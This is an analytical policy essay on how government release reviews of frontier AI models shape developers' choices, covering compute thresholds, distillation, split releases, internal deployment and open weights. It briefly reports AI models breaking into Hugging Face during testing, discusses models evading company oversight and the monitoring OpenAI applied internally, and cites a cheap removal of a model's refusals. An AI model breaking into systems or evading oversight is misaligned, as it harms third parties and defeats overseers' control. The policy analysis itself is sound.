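Developers have improved their data, architectures and training methods, so the same number of operations now produces a more capable model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a measure called "effective compute" that adjusts for these improvements. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds, a model that once took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>25</sup>. Its developer would then avoid the EU's presumption unintentionally.

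In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, and the small model keeps much of the large one's performance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that this separates a model's abilities from the training run that first produced them. The definition of training compute in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't mention the compute that went into a larger model used for distillation.

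Letting a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times, also often improves its answers without further training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that matches one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> by using 10,000 times as much computing to answer. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost $100, which is far too much for ordinary chat but possibly cheap for finding a serious flaw in a bank's software. Using extra reasoning in place of training therefore makes more sense for a few valuable tasks than across a whole business.

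Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the American and European thresholds don't count the computing a model uses when it runs, and concludes that training compute is still a useful first filter but isn't enough on its own. The EU's duties for covered models partly account for this computing, since a signatory to the Code of Practice has to update its Model Report if a large increase materially changes what the model can do. However, a model that starts below the threshold never becomes covered unless the Commission designates it.

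These trends should make avoiding review more attractive. In the earlier example, the smaller model became the better choice once the review took more than about 23 days. If distillation raised that model's revenue from 75 units to 90, the threshold would fall to about eight days. This applies only where compute triggers the review, not where officials measure hacking ability, as they do under Executive Order 14409.

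### Claude Sonnet 5

On 30 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still suspended, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, to everyone at once. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic described its performance as close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, then its strongest generally available model. Sonnet 5 did much worse than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks, and in a test with known flaws in the Firefox browser, it never produced a full working exploit.

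Willison thinks the weak cyber results help explain how Anthropic could release the model without the government blocking it (Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*). This is a plausible account of why officials didn't object, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made or released the model because of those results.

Sonnet 5 gave Anthropic's customers a lower price but didn't replace the model they had lost. The release looks like substitution because Anthropic couldn't sell its best model and put out a cheaper one, but customers already had Opus 4.8, which was more capable than Sonnet 5 and which the export controls didn't cover. For this reason, Mowshowitz called the release "a relatively minor development" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

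Anthropic must also have started on Sonnet 5 well before the letter of 12 June, because training the model, trying it with early customers and writing a system card of more than 140 pages would be hard to fit into 18 days. Sonnet 5 succeeded Sonnet 4.6 in a series that Anthropic updates regularly. The suspension might have moved the launch by a few days, but Anthropic hasn't published the date it originally planned.

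Anthropic may have kept Sonnet 5 weak at hacking to keep it outside review, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under export limits. The model was close to Opus 4.8 on general work but far behind it on exploits, and Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity. But the weakness predates the executive order. Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released before the order, also failed to produce a working Firefox exploit, and Sonnet 5 had partial success slightly more often than Sonnet 4.6 did.

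Anthropic had other reasons to leave out cyber training. Without it, Sonnet 5 could have the lighter safeguards of the company's Opus models, which block fewer legitimate requests than Fable's. Anthropic's own safety framework also has fewer requirements for models that don't extend what its models can already do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company tested Sonnet 5 for biological risks with automated evaluations only, skipping the expert testing and human trials that take the most time. A smaller model can therefore be easier to release even if no government is involved.

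### GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna

OpenAI's launch four days earlier is stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. The company restricted all three versions of GPT-5.6 to the limited preview, although Terra and Luna were cheaper and less capable than Sol. Only about 20 approved organisations could use Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, even though GPT-5.5 was already available to the public.

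Terra's abilities alone don't easily explain this. Officials may have asked for limits on the whole family, perhaps because they hadn't worked out how to treat the versions separately. Or they may have been concerned mainly about Sol, and OpenAI may have preferred a single launch. OpenAI hasn't said which. If OpenAI chose a single launch, it could have kept a smaller model outside the request but didn't try.

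The smaller versions still carried risks, though. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI gave even Luna the kind of safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse that it had once reserved for its most advanced models. A cheap model may also reach more people. Luna later became the default for free ChatGPT users, while Sol is available only to subscribers (OpenAI). An official worried about misuse by the general public might reasonably give Luna as much attention as Sol.

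In the worked example, a developer with both sizes ready would sell the smaller one during the review and the larger one afterwards. OpenAI did not do this in June, and in September it seems to have released the larger model first. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and added the less powerful GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same system card on 22 September. One reason may be that developers often distill small models from large ones, in which case the small model isn't ready when the review of the large one begins.

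### Splitting a release by risk

Instead of releasing a smaller model, a developer can limit which requests its public model handles. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, passed requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model*.

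This split is better for a developer than selling a smaller model because most customers never ask for an exploit and so get nearly the full value of the large model. Anthropic could therefore charge twice as much for Fable as for Opus 4.8. The main drawback is that safeguards also stop some legitimate work. A biologist or security engineer who isn't on the approved list may get the weaker model's answer to a harmless question.

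The June letter covered both versions, so the split did not protect Fable. But the split let officials restore access in stages. They could start with Mythos, even though it was riskier, because they could list the organisations that would receive it.

Whether a split can avoid review depends on which version officials test. If they test the model without its safeguards, both versions have the same abilities and both need review. If they test the public version, strong safeguards might bring it below the threshold. The executive order refers to a model's cyber capabilities, which suggests testing without safeguards, but the benchmarking process is classified.

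OpenAI divided Astra in a similar way and planned to widen access to its restricted cyber functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published scores for Astra's ability to write exploits came from the restricted-access version, not the one ordinary users have. In November, OpenAI introduced a separate model for security work, which it is offering to vetted defenders (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

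Review probably didn't create this practice, since OpenAI's tiers for cyber work date from February, four months before the order. But review may encourage it, because a developer that already has a restricted version and a list of vetted users can quickly offer officials a compromise. A developer with a single product can only delay that product's release.

### Why a release review can miss the strongest models

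A company can also avoid a release review by using a model only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would always be used first inside the companies that developed them. Some delay before release is unavoidable because a developer has to test a model before selling it, but a review that applies only at release gives the developer a reason to wait longer.

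*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this matters for safety. Employees often use versions that refuse nothing, and a company may let a model read its private code, change its systems or start training runs, which it would not allow a customer's chatbot to do. Outsiders are also less likely to learn of strange behaviour in an internal model, because it lacks the millions of users who report problems with a public one, and the company decides whether to share any reports.

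Regulators may have the power to demand documents about a model, but they can't ask for them until they know the model exists. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025. Under the bill, officials could have requested a covered developer's code and weights, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applied only once the developer gave access to someone outside the company.

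A review at release also doesn't prevent harm during testing, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

### What the rules require inside the company

SB 53 addresses internal use more directly than most laws. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its employees use. But a large developer's published safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

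The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long a company uses a model, how many employees use it, or how much the company relies on the results. A company could let a hundred engineers work with a new model for two months and still argue that this was development.

Large developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office doesn't get the test results, and the law gives it no way to check the summaries independently. A model can also change a lot in three months. A company might assess a model in January, train it daily on the company's own code through February, and be using a considerably more capable version by March.

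The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal use in the EU is probably covered, because the exemption for scientific research is narrow. No court has tested this reading. In practice, developers must submit the detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would see mainly the company's general safety framework.

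The American framework's limits on employee access, reported by Axios, apply only during the 30-day review. If a developer starts using a model internally on 1 June and gives it to officials on 1 September, its staff will have used it for three months without these limits. The framework encourages this order because officials prefer to see a version close to release.

The limit on employee access adds most to the cost of review for the companies that get the most from internal use. In the worked example, the one-month review cost 32 units in lost sales and testing. If a month of internal use is worth another 10 units and employees lose all access, the cost rises to 42. A developer could avoid the extra cost by submitting the model later, after its staff had finished the most valuable work, or by never offering it for sale. The rule might protect a dangerous model from theft or misuse for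 a month but also give companies a reason to keep such models to themselves for longer.

### What is known about internal use

Astra is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and could call in staff to stop a task. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions, and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

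These limits slowed OpenAI down. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. But the limits came from OpenAI's framework, not from a government review, and the company may have been more cautious than usual because it had just had a serious incident.

OpenAI's dates show that it was using Astra internally by 7 August, nearly four weeks before the first outside organisations got it. It has not published when employees first had access. OpenAI told the government about Astra's abilities and released the model soon after its safeguards were ready, and there is no sign that it kept the model in-house to avoid the review.

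In the one known case of the US government stopping a company from using its own model, it used export controls rather than a release review. The June controls covered foreign employees as well as customers, and Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for its own staff too. Mowshowitz reported that all of Anthropic's employees regained access on 26 June, when officials allowed the model back for selected American organisations. Export law could apply to use inside the company because giving a foreign employee access to a model can count as an export, even if the model never leaves the company.

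To find out whether reviews keep models in-house for longer, researchers would have to compare the time from first internal use to release before and after June 2026. Developers rarely publish the date of first internal use, and Epoch AI's data leave out unannounced models. California's summaries may contain some of this information, but companies file them confidentially and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests.

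## Does exempting open weights from review encourage developers to publish them?

No developer is known to have published a model's weights to avoid a government review. Because American officials ask to see only closed models, the exemption gives developers a reason to publish, but a weak one for nearly every company. The developers most likely to face a review earn the most from keeping their models closed, and those that would lose little by publishing probably wouldn't have faced a review anyway.

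### What a developer saves and loses by publishing

Under the framework as reported in August, a company whose new model is unusually good at hacking can either give officials up to 30 days with the model and then sell access, or publish the weights at once. Fortune reported that some people who follow the industry thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others thought it could hurt open-weight companies by pushing customers towards closed models that seemed to have government approval. Both could be right, because an exemption can make a model easier to release and still make customers trust it less.

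In the earlier worked example, the large closed model earns 100 units without a review and 68 after a one-month review, and a smaller closed model that needs no review earns 75. Without any review, publishing the large model's weights is more profitable only if hosting and services bring in more than 100 units. If only closed models are reviewed, that threshold falls to 75, because the smaller model becomes the best closed option. The exemption therefore changes the decision only for a developer that would earn between 75 and 100 units from an open model.

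That range narrows to between 85 and 100 if the review takes 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's limited preview. It narrows to between 91 and 100 if the developer can sell the smaller model while it waits. Few companies are likely to be in any of these ranges, because they would have to earn at least three quarters as much from a model they give away as from one they sell.

Open models earn less partly because other companies can sell access to them. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, seven other platforms offered the model through an API the same day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Any of them can try to undercut Meta. A company that sells something else is in a different position. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out, Nvidia benefits from every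 additional model that creates demand for its chips, so it has good reason to publish weights with or without an exemption.

A developer that publishes its weights also gives up control. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* supports open weights, but accepts that providers of closed models keep full control over how people use their models, and that this encourages those providers to invest in frequent updates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they become more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights.

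Being able to cut off users could matter in court. If a closed model's developer learns that criminals are using the model, it can shut their accounts and later prove that it did so, while an open model's developer can point only to its licence, which people may ignore. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

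The exemption may also be temporary. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, says that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump. Because officials may change the rule, a developer can't rely on it when planning next year's model, but it can quickly publish one it has already trained. The framework reportedly does not restrict open models after release, so anyone who published before a change would keep the benefit. If the exemption were a strong incentive, developers should have rushed to release models they had already trained after the August briefing.

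Many developers may not have known enough about the framework to respond to it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

### If the review covers open weights as well

Extending the review to open-weight models would remove the incentive to publish that the exemption creates. If open and closed models faced the same one-month wait, and income from both declined on the same schedule, the large model's developer would prefer publishing to closed sales only if an open model could earn more than 100 units, the same threshold as with no review. But officials would have good reasons to be stricter with open models, which could easily create an incentive not to publish.

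Suppose a flaw in a model does the same damage every week until someone fixes it. If the developer of a closed model fixes it in one week, while flawed copies of an open model stay in use for a year, the flaw does 52 times as much damage in the open model. Officials who would accept a 5% chance of such a flaw in a closed model should therefore accept only about a 0.1% chance in an open one.

Reviewers would also have to test modified versions of an open-weight model, as well as the one the developer planned to publish. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. The EU's Code of Practice addresses the same problem by encouraging open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, since they can do little monitoring afterwards.

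If these extra checks doubled the wait to two months, an open model would need to be worth about 156 units without a review to match the 68 units that the closed one earns after its one-month review. Almost no developers would then publish a covered model's weights at launch. They could still sell it as a closed model first and publish the weights later, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and by then officials would have evidence from real use.

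### The fight over SB 1047

California debated this question in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to open and closed models alike if training them took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks, take reasonable care to prevent them and follow a written safety plan, but they would not have needed the state's approval to release a model. The attorney general could have sued developers who failed to meet these requirements.

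Two parts of the bill alarmed people who worked with open weights. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. They would also have had to consider what others might do with the model after modifying it. Developers can limit or forbid fine-tuning of a closed model, but with an open one they would have been responsible for modifications they couldn't control.

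Legislators changed both parts. They limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using more than $10 million and enough compute would become responsible for the result in place of the original developer. Wiener considered the open-source problem largely solved.

Opponents disagreed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned that developers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared that someone could switch those models off. Meta also opposed the bill. Someone could still remove a model's safeguards with a fine-tuning run that cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer would then have remained exposed to liability.

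Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss dangerous smaller ones. California's later law, SB 53, does not include a shutdown requirement.

SB 1047 never took effect, so it provides no data on how many developers would have stopped publishing weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with open weights in July 2024, during the debate over the bill, but training that model took less than half the compute needed for the bill to cover it. The episode is better evidence of how companies respond politically. Meta fought the bill, which would have burdened open models, before it had to choose between complying and withholding their weights.

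### Open releases before and after August 2026

The table lists prominent open releases and two notable moves towards closed models. White House officials briefed companies on the exemption on 4 August 2026.

| Developer and model | Date | Weights | Reported or likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama | From February 2023 | Open | Influence over what other developers build |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Open | Credibility and wide use |
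| Alibaba, Qwen3 | April 2025 | Open | Sales of cloud services |
| Baidu, Ernie 4.5 | June 2025 | Open, after a closed strategy | Pressure from successful open models |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 and K3 | July 2025 and July 2026 | Open | Credibility and wide use |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | Wider access to American models |
| Mistral, Large 3 | By December 2025 | Open | The company's usual practice |
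| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | A new start after Llama's mixed reception |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Use on people's own computers |
| Meta, Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Security and performance |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | Wider access and local use |
| Mistral, Large 4 | By October 2026 | Open | Competition with Chinese open models |

None of these developers is known to have cited a government review, or an exemption from one, as its reason for opening or closing a model. That doesn't rule out an influence, since a company might not admit to avoiding a review. But most of the open releases came before the exemption existed, and the companies that published weights afterwards had already done so before it.

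The table also covers only about eleven weeks after the briefing, too short a time to compare the rate of releases before and after it. Any increase would be hard to interpret, because the exemption may itself have resulted from support for open models. White House adviser David Sacks had publicly championed open weights by late July. The Daily Signal reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump and two cabinet members the week before the briefing. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights promote competition, widen access and give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on."

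The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". If companies and officials were both reacting to the success of Chinese models, open releases and the exemption would appear together even if neither caused the other.

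### Meta's changes of direction

Meta is the best test, because it has moved both toward and away from open models and attended the White House briefing. Citing the risks of more advanced AI, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from the Llama family. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models. That was almost two months before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, so the exemption can't have prompted the promise.

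On 10 August, six days after the briefing, Meta published Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. It had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days before that promise, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Customers already had access, so opening the weights could not save Meta any delay, even though the timing looks suspicious. Meta then took until October to publish the weights. A company trying to avoid a review would have published them before selling access.

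Glimmer isn't a convincing case either. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta designed it to run on a laptop. Such a small model probably lacked the state-of-the-art hacking ability that brings a closed model under review. Even Meta's larger models might not have been covered, according to Ramkumar's sources.

Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, the Meta essay he published with Glimmer, that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He also described a two-month lead over competitors as incredibly valuable. This supports the idea that a 30-day review is a burden to a developer.

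However, he did not present open weights as a way around it. He proposed that leading developers give the government versions of their models during training, along with technical staff to help secure important systems. This would give officials access earlier than the August framework reportedly does, and the public would not have to wait. His case for open models was that they spread power more widely and help the United States compete with China.

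Commercial motives fit Meta's behaviour better. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Patience interprets the releases as a way to get Meta's models onto hardware that it doesn't control. Meta optimised Muse Spark Open for Apple's desktop computers, two of which can together run the whole model.

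The clearest evidence against the idea that developers open weights to avoid review is Muse Wonder, which Meta launched in October and kept closed. It is more advanced than Muse Spark and so more likely to need a review, yet Meta opened Muse Spark. Meta's Alexandr Wang said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This fits Qiu and colleagues' model, in which developers tend to keep strong models closed even when a rule favours openness.

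Meta also did extra work to release Muse Spark's weights. It gave the model additional safety training because people would be able to download it, and tested it against the company's own safety framework. An exemption from government review doesn't remove that work.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

China's rules could in principle favour open release, because a public chatbot needs an accepted filing but publishing weights apparently does not. Özcan and colleagues write that the rules cover both open and closed models. That is compatible with an exemption for publishing weights if it means that a public service needs a filing whether its model is open or closed.

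The timing doesn't suggest that this difference was important. The rules took effect in August 2023, and Baidu received approval for its Ernie chatbot within weeks, but it kept its main models closed for almost two more years. By the time it opened Ernie 4.5 in 2025, it had long since shown that it could get a closed model approved. Under the same rules, Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in April 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed when it released it that September.

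Developers of open models even have a reason to seek approval under the rules. Services built on an already filed model go through a simpler process, which makes that model more attractive to Chinese customers.

Competition explains the pattern better than the exemption does. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the success of models with permissive licences put pressure on other developers to publish their own. Developers also loosened their licences under this pressure. DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use when it published V3 in December 2024, but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence a month later. Alibaba limited two versions of Qwen2.5 to research, but gave Qwen3 a licence that allows nearly any use. A developer that only wanted to escape review would have had no reason to loosen its licence.

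Reputation was probably important too, especially for companies little known outside China. Researchers at these companies see open release as a way to gain credibility in the worldwide AI community. Foreign customers can also inspect an open model and keep their data on their own machines, so they need less trust in its developer.

The shortage of advanced chips gives smaller companies another motive to publish their weights. A company that can't get enough chips to serve millions of users loses less by letting other people run its model on their own hardware. Dean Ball, quoted by Stout, has called China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". This explanation fits DeepSeek and Z.AI, which lack large cloud businesses and use other companies' computing. It fits Alibaba less well, because Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider and uses its open models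 to attract customers to its paid services.

Ball also attributes the strategy to China's usual practice of aggressive exports. Stout doubts that giving models away could work as predatory pricing, because a company would eventually have to raise its prices to recover its losses, which it can't easily do when anyone may copy the weights. Companies can still export open models to win users and then sell those users other things, and Meinhardt and colleagues think they are trying to do this.

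Chinese government support has helped, but it has mostly been encouragement. China's national AI plan promoted open source as early as 2017, and some local governments now fund organisations that work with open-source communities. But DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a serious incident could lead the government to restrict open models quickly.

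The American exemption can't explain Chinese developers' open-weight releases, since they were publishing leading models long before August 2026 and were never likely to submit them for American review. The exemption also doesn't protect them from other American measures. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable.

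### The EU's partial exemption

The headline material on Kitson's article describes Muse Spark Open as a model meant to take advantage of exemptions in the EU's AI Act. Meta's announcement doesn't mention the Act, and it is doubtful that the model qualifies, because Meta published it under its own licence with "limited commercial terms" and the European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly.

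The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time. By the usual formula, it would reach the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after training on about 40 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Meta's announcement doesn't give the number of tokens, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

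Muse Glimmer is more likely to qualify because it is much smaller and has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0. But qualifying would spare Meta only some technical documentation, a small benefit compared with the income a developer gives up by publishing a model that customers would pay for.

Meta's earlier choices also suggest that the exemption has little influence on the company. The exemption was already in force when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4's multimodal models but denied Europeans a licence to use them, so any paperwork the exemption saved was not enough reason for Meta to offer them in the EU.

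Mistral, the French developer, probably does not publish weights to escape European rules. It has published open weights since 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it was also reported to have committed to the Code of Practice in 2025, though the Code is voluntary and its safety chapter adds work for the developers of the largest models.

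## Do customers turn to open-weight models when reviewed models are held back?

Some customers probably do, but public data show no clear shift to open-weight models while the US government was holding back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Open-weight models had been gaining users for months, mainly because they were cheap, and the effect of a few weeks of restrictions is hard to detect against that trend. A longer delay could have a larger effect, especially for tasks in which open models are nearly as good as closed ones.

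### How a delay can move customers

While a closed model is held for review, a company that planned to buy it can wait, stay with the developer's previous model, buy from another closed developer, or use an open-weight model. Only the last choice increases the use of open weights, and it does so even if no developer changes how it releases models.

A company choosing a model will compare open-weight models with the best closed model it can buy today, so a review shortens the closed models' lead by the length of the delay. If open models are normally seven months behind and review delays every closed model by one month, customers see a six-month lead. Later reviews don't shorten the lead further if they take no longer and developers keep training at the same pace.

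### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so comparisons of Chinese and American models give a rough idea of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. At the same hearing, Chan (2026) put the lag at several months or more.

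The gap in hacking ability seems to be smaller. In November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on Chinese open-weight models. It says an American developer found in September that Z.AI's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, called Z.AI's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That ranking covers only open models, so the five-month figure depends on the American developer's test.

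On some tasks, open-weight models are only weeks behind. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Anthropic had launched Fable 37 days earlier. Overall, though, sceptical observers rated K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026, Stout writes.

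The share of the lead that a delay removes depends on which of these gaps applies:

| Measure | Lead of closed models | Removed by a 13-day delay | Removed by a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since 2023 | 7 months | 6% | 14% |
| Building exploits | 5 months | 9% | 20% |
| Front-end coding, on one leaderboard | 37 days | 35% | 82% |

A delay as short as GPT-5.6's would leave reviewed models with most of their lead over open-weight models in general ability. But a one-month review could remove nearly all of their lead on tasks where open models catch up within weeks.

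Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest models for security work only to approved customers, so an open-weight model may be the most capable one available to a security engineer without approval. Attackers can use it too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairs' report estimates that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Restrictions probably push more customers towards open weights in security work than in any other field, but developers chose many of these restrictions themselves and would have them even without a review.

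Distillation and Chinese policy could both weaken the effect of a delay. The chairs conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a review that keeps a closed model off the market also keeps it from the developers who would copy it, and open models may arrive later too. China may also stop releasing its best models openly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which frontier models would need a security review and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

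### Usage while Fable was offline

The most detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used these data to calculate each company's share of the tokens that users sent to models in June. Anthropic switched Fable off on 12 June.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
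|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.AI | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The post concludes that Z.AI took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly, from 67.6% in the week of the shutdown to 65.8% two weeks later. Z.AI gained 6.7 percentage points, while the other four together lost 8.5. Market shares can't show where individual users went, but these changes fit users switching from one Chinese model to another better than users switching from American models to Chinese ones.

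The zeros for Z.AI can't be right either. The post's own daily figures show Z.AI's older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total, so Z.AI gained less than the table suggests.

Judging by the daily figures, users seem to have responded mainly to the launch of Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.2, rather than to the shutdown. For the first three days after Fable went offline, Z.AI's traffic stayed between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual level, though two of those days were a weekend. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and to 600 billion the next day, before settling at around 330 billion. An analyst told IT Brew that adoption of Chinese models has tended to spike when a new one attracts a lot of attention.

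The shutdown may still have made that launch more successful, since fewer developers might have tried GLM-5.2 if Fable had been available that week. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.AI's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" while promoting GLM-5.2 as fully open.

Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only about 5% over those two weeks, while OpenRouter's total grew. Few customers had built anything on Fable because it had been on sale for only three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available.

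The post's data end on 29 June, three days after the GPT-5.6 preview began, so there are no comparable figures for most of the preview. Any effect of that delay would also be harder to detect. Only OpenAI's early testers had used GPT-5.6, so customers kept using the models they already had.

### The trend before June

Open-weight models had been gaining share on OpenRouter for much longer. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) reports that closed models had about 60% of usage and open ones 40% in March 2026, and that the split had reversed by mid-June. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that Chinese developers of open models went from about 2% of usage in mid-2025 to more than 50% a year later.

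A shift of 20 points in three months is about 1.5 points a week. At that rate, closed models would have lost about three points every two weeks in the spring, as much as Anthropic lost in the two weeks after the shutdown. Even if every user who left Anthropic had moved to an open model, the change would not stand out from the trend.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. A large company with an annual contract may buy directly from Anthropic and never appear in the data. The shares count tokens rather than spending, so they give a lot of weight to cheap models doing routine work in bulk. Other customers are slower to switch. ITPro describes research in which developers typically chose closed models even when an open one performed better and cost less.

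### Why companies say they use Chinese models

The House chairs studied three American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026)

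The chairs attribute this adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. They conclude that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality. The best American one ranked tenth in the list they consulted, behind six Chinese models. Their five main findings do not include the suspension or delay of American models as a reason for the adoption. The foreword mentions that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but only to show how quickly a Chinese model caught up.

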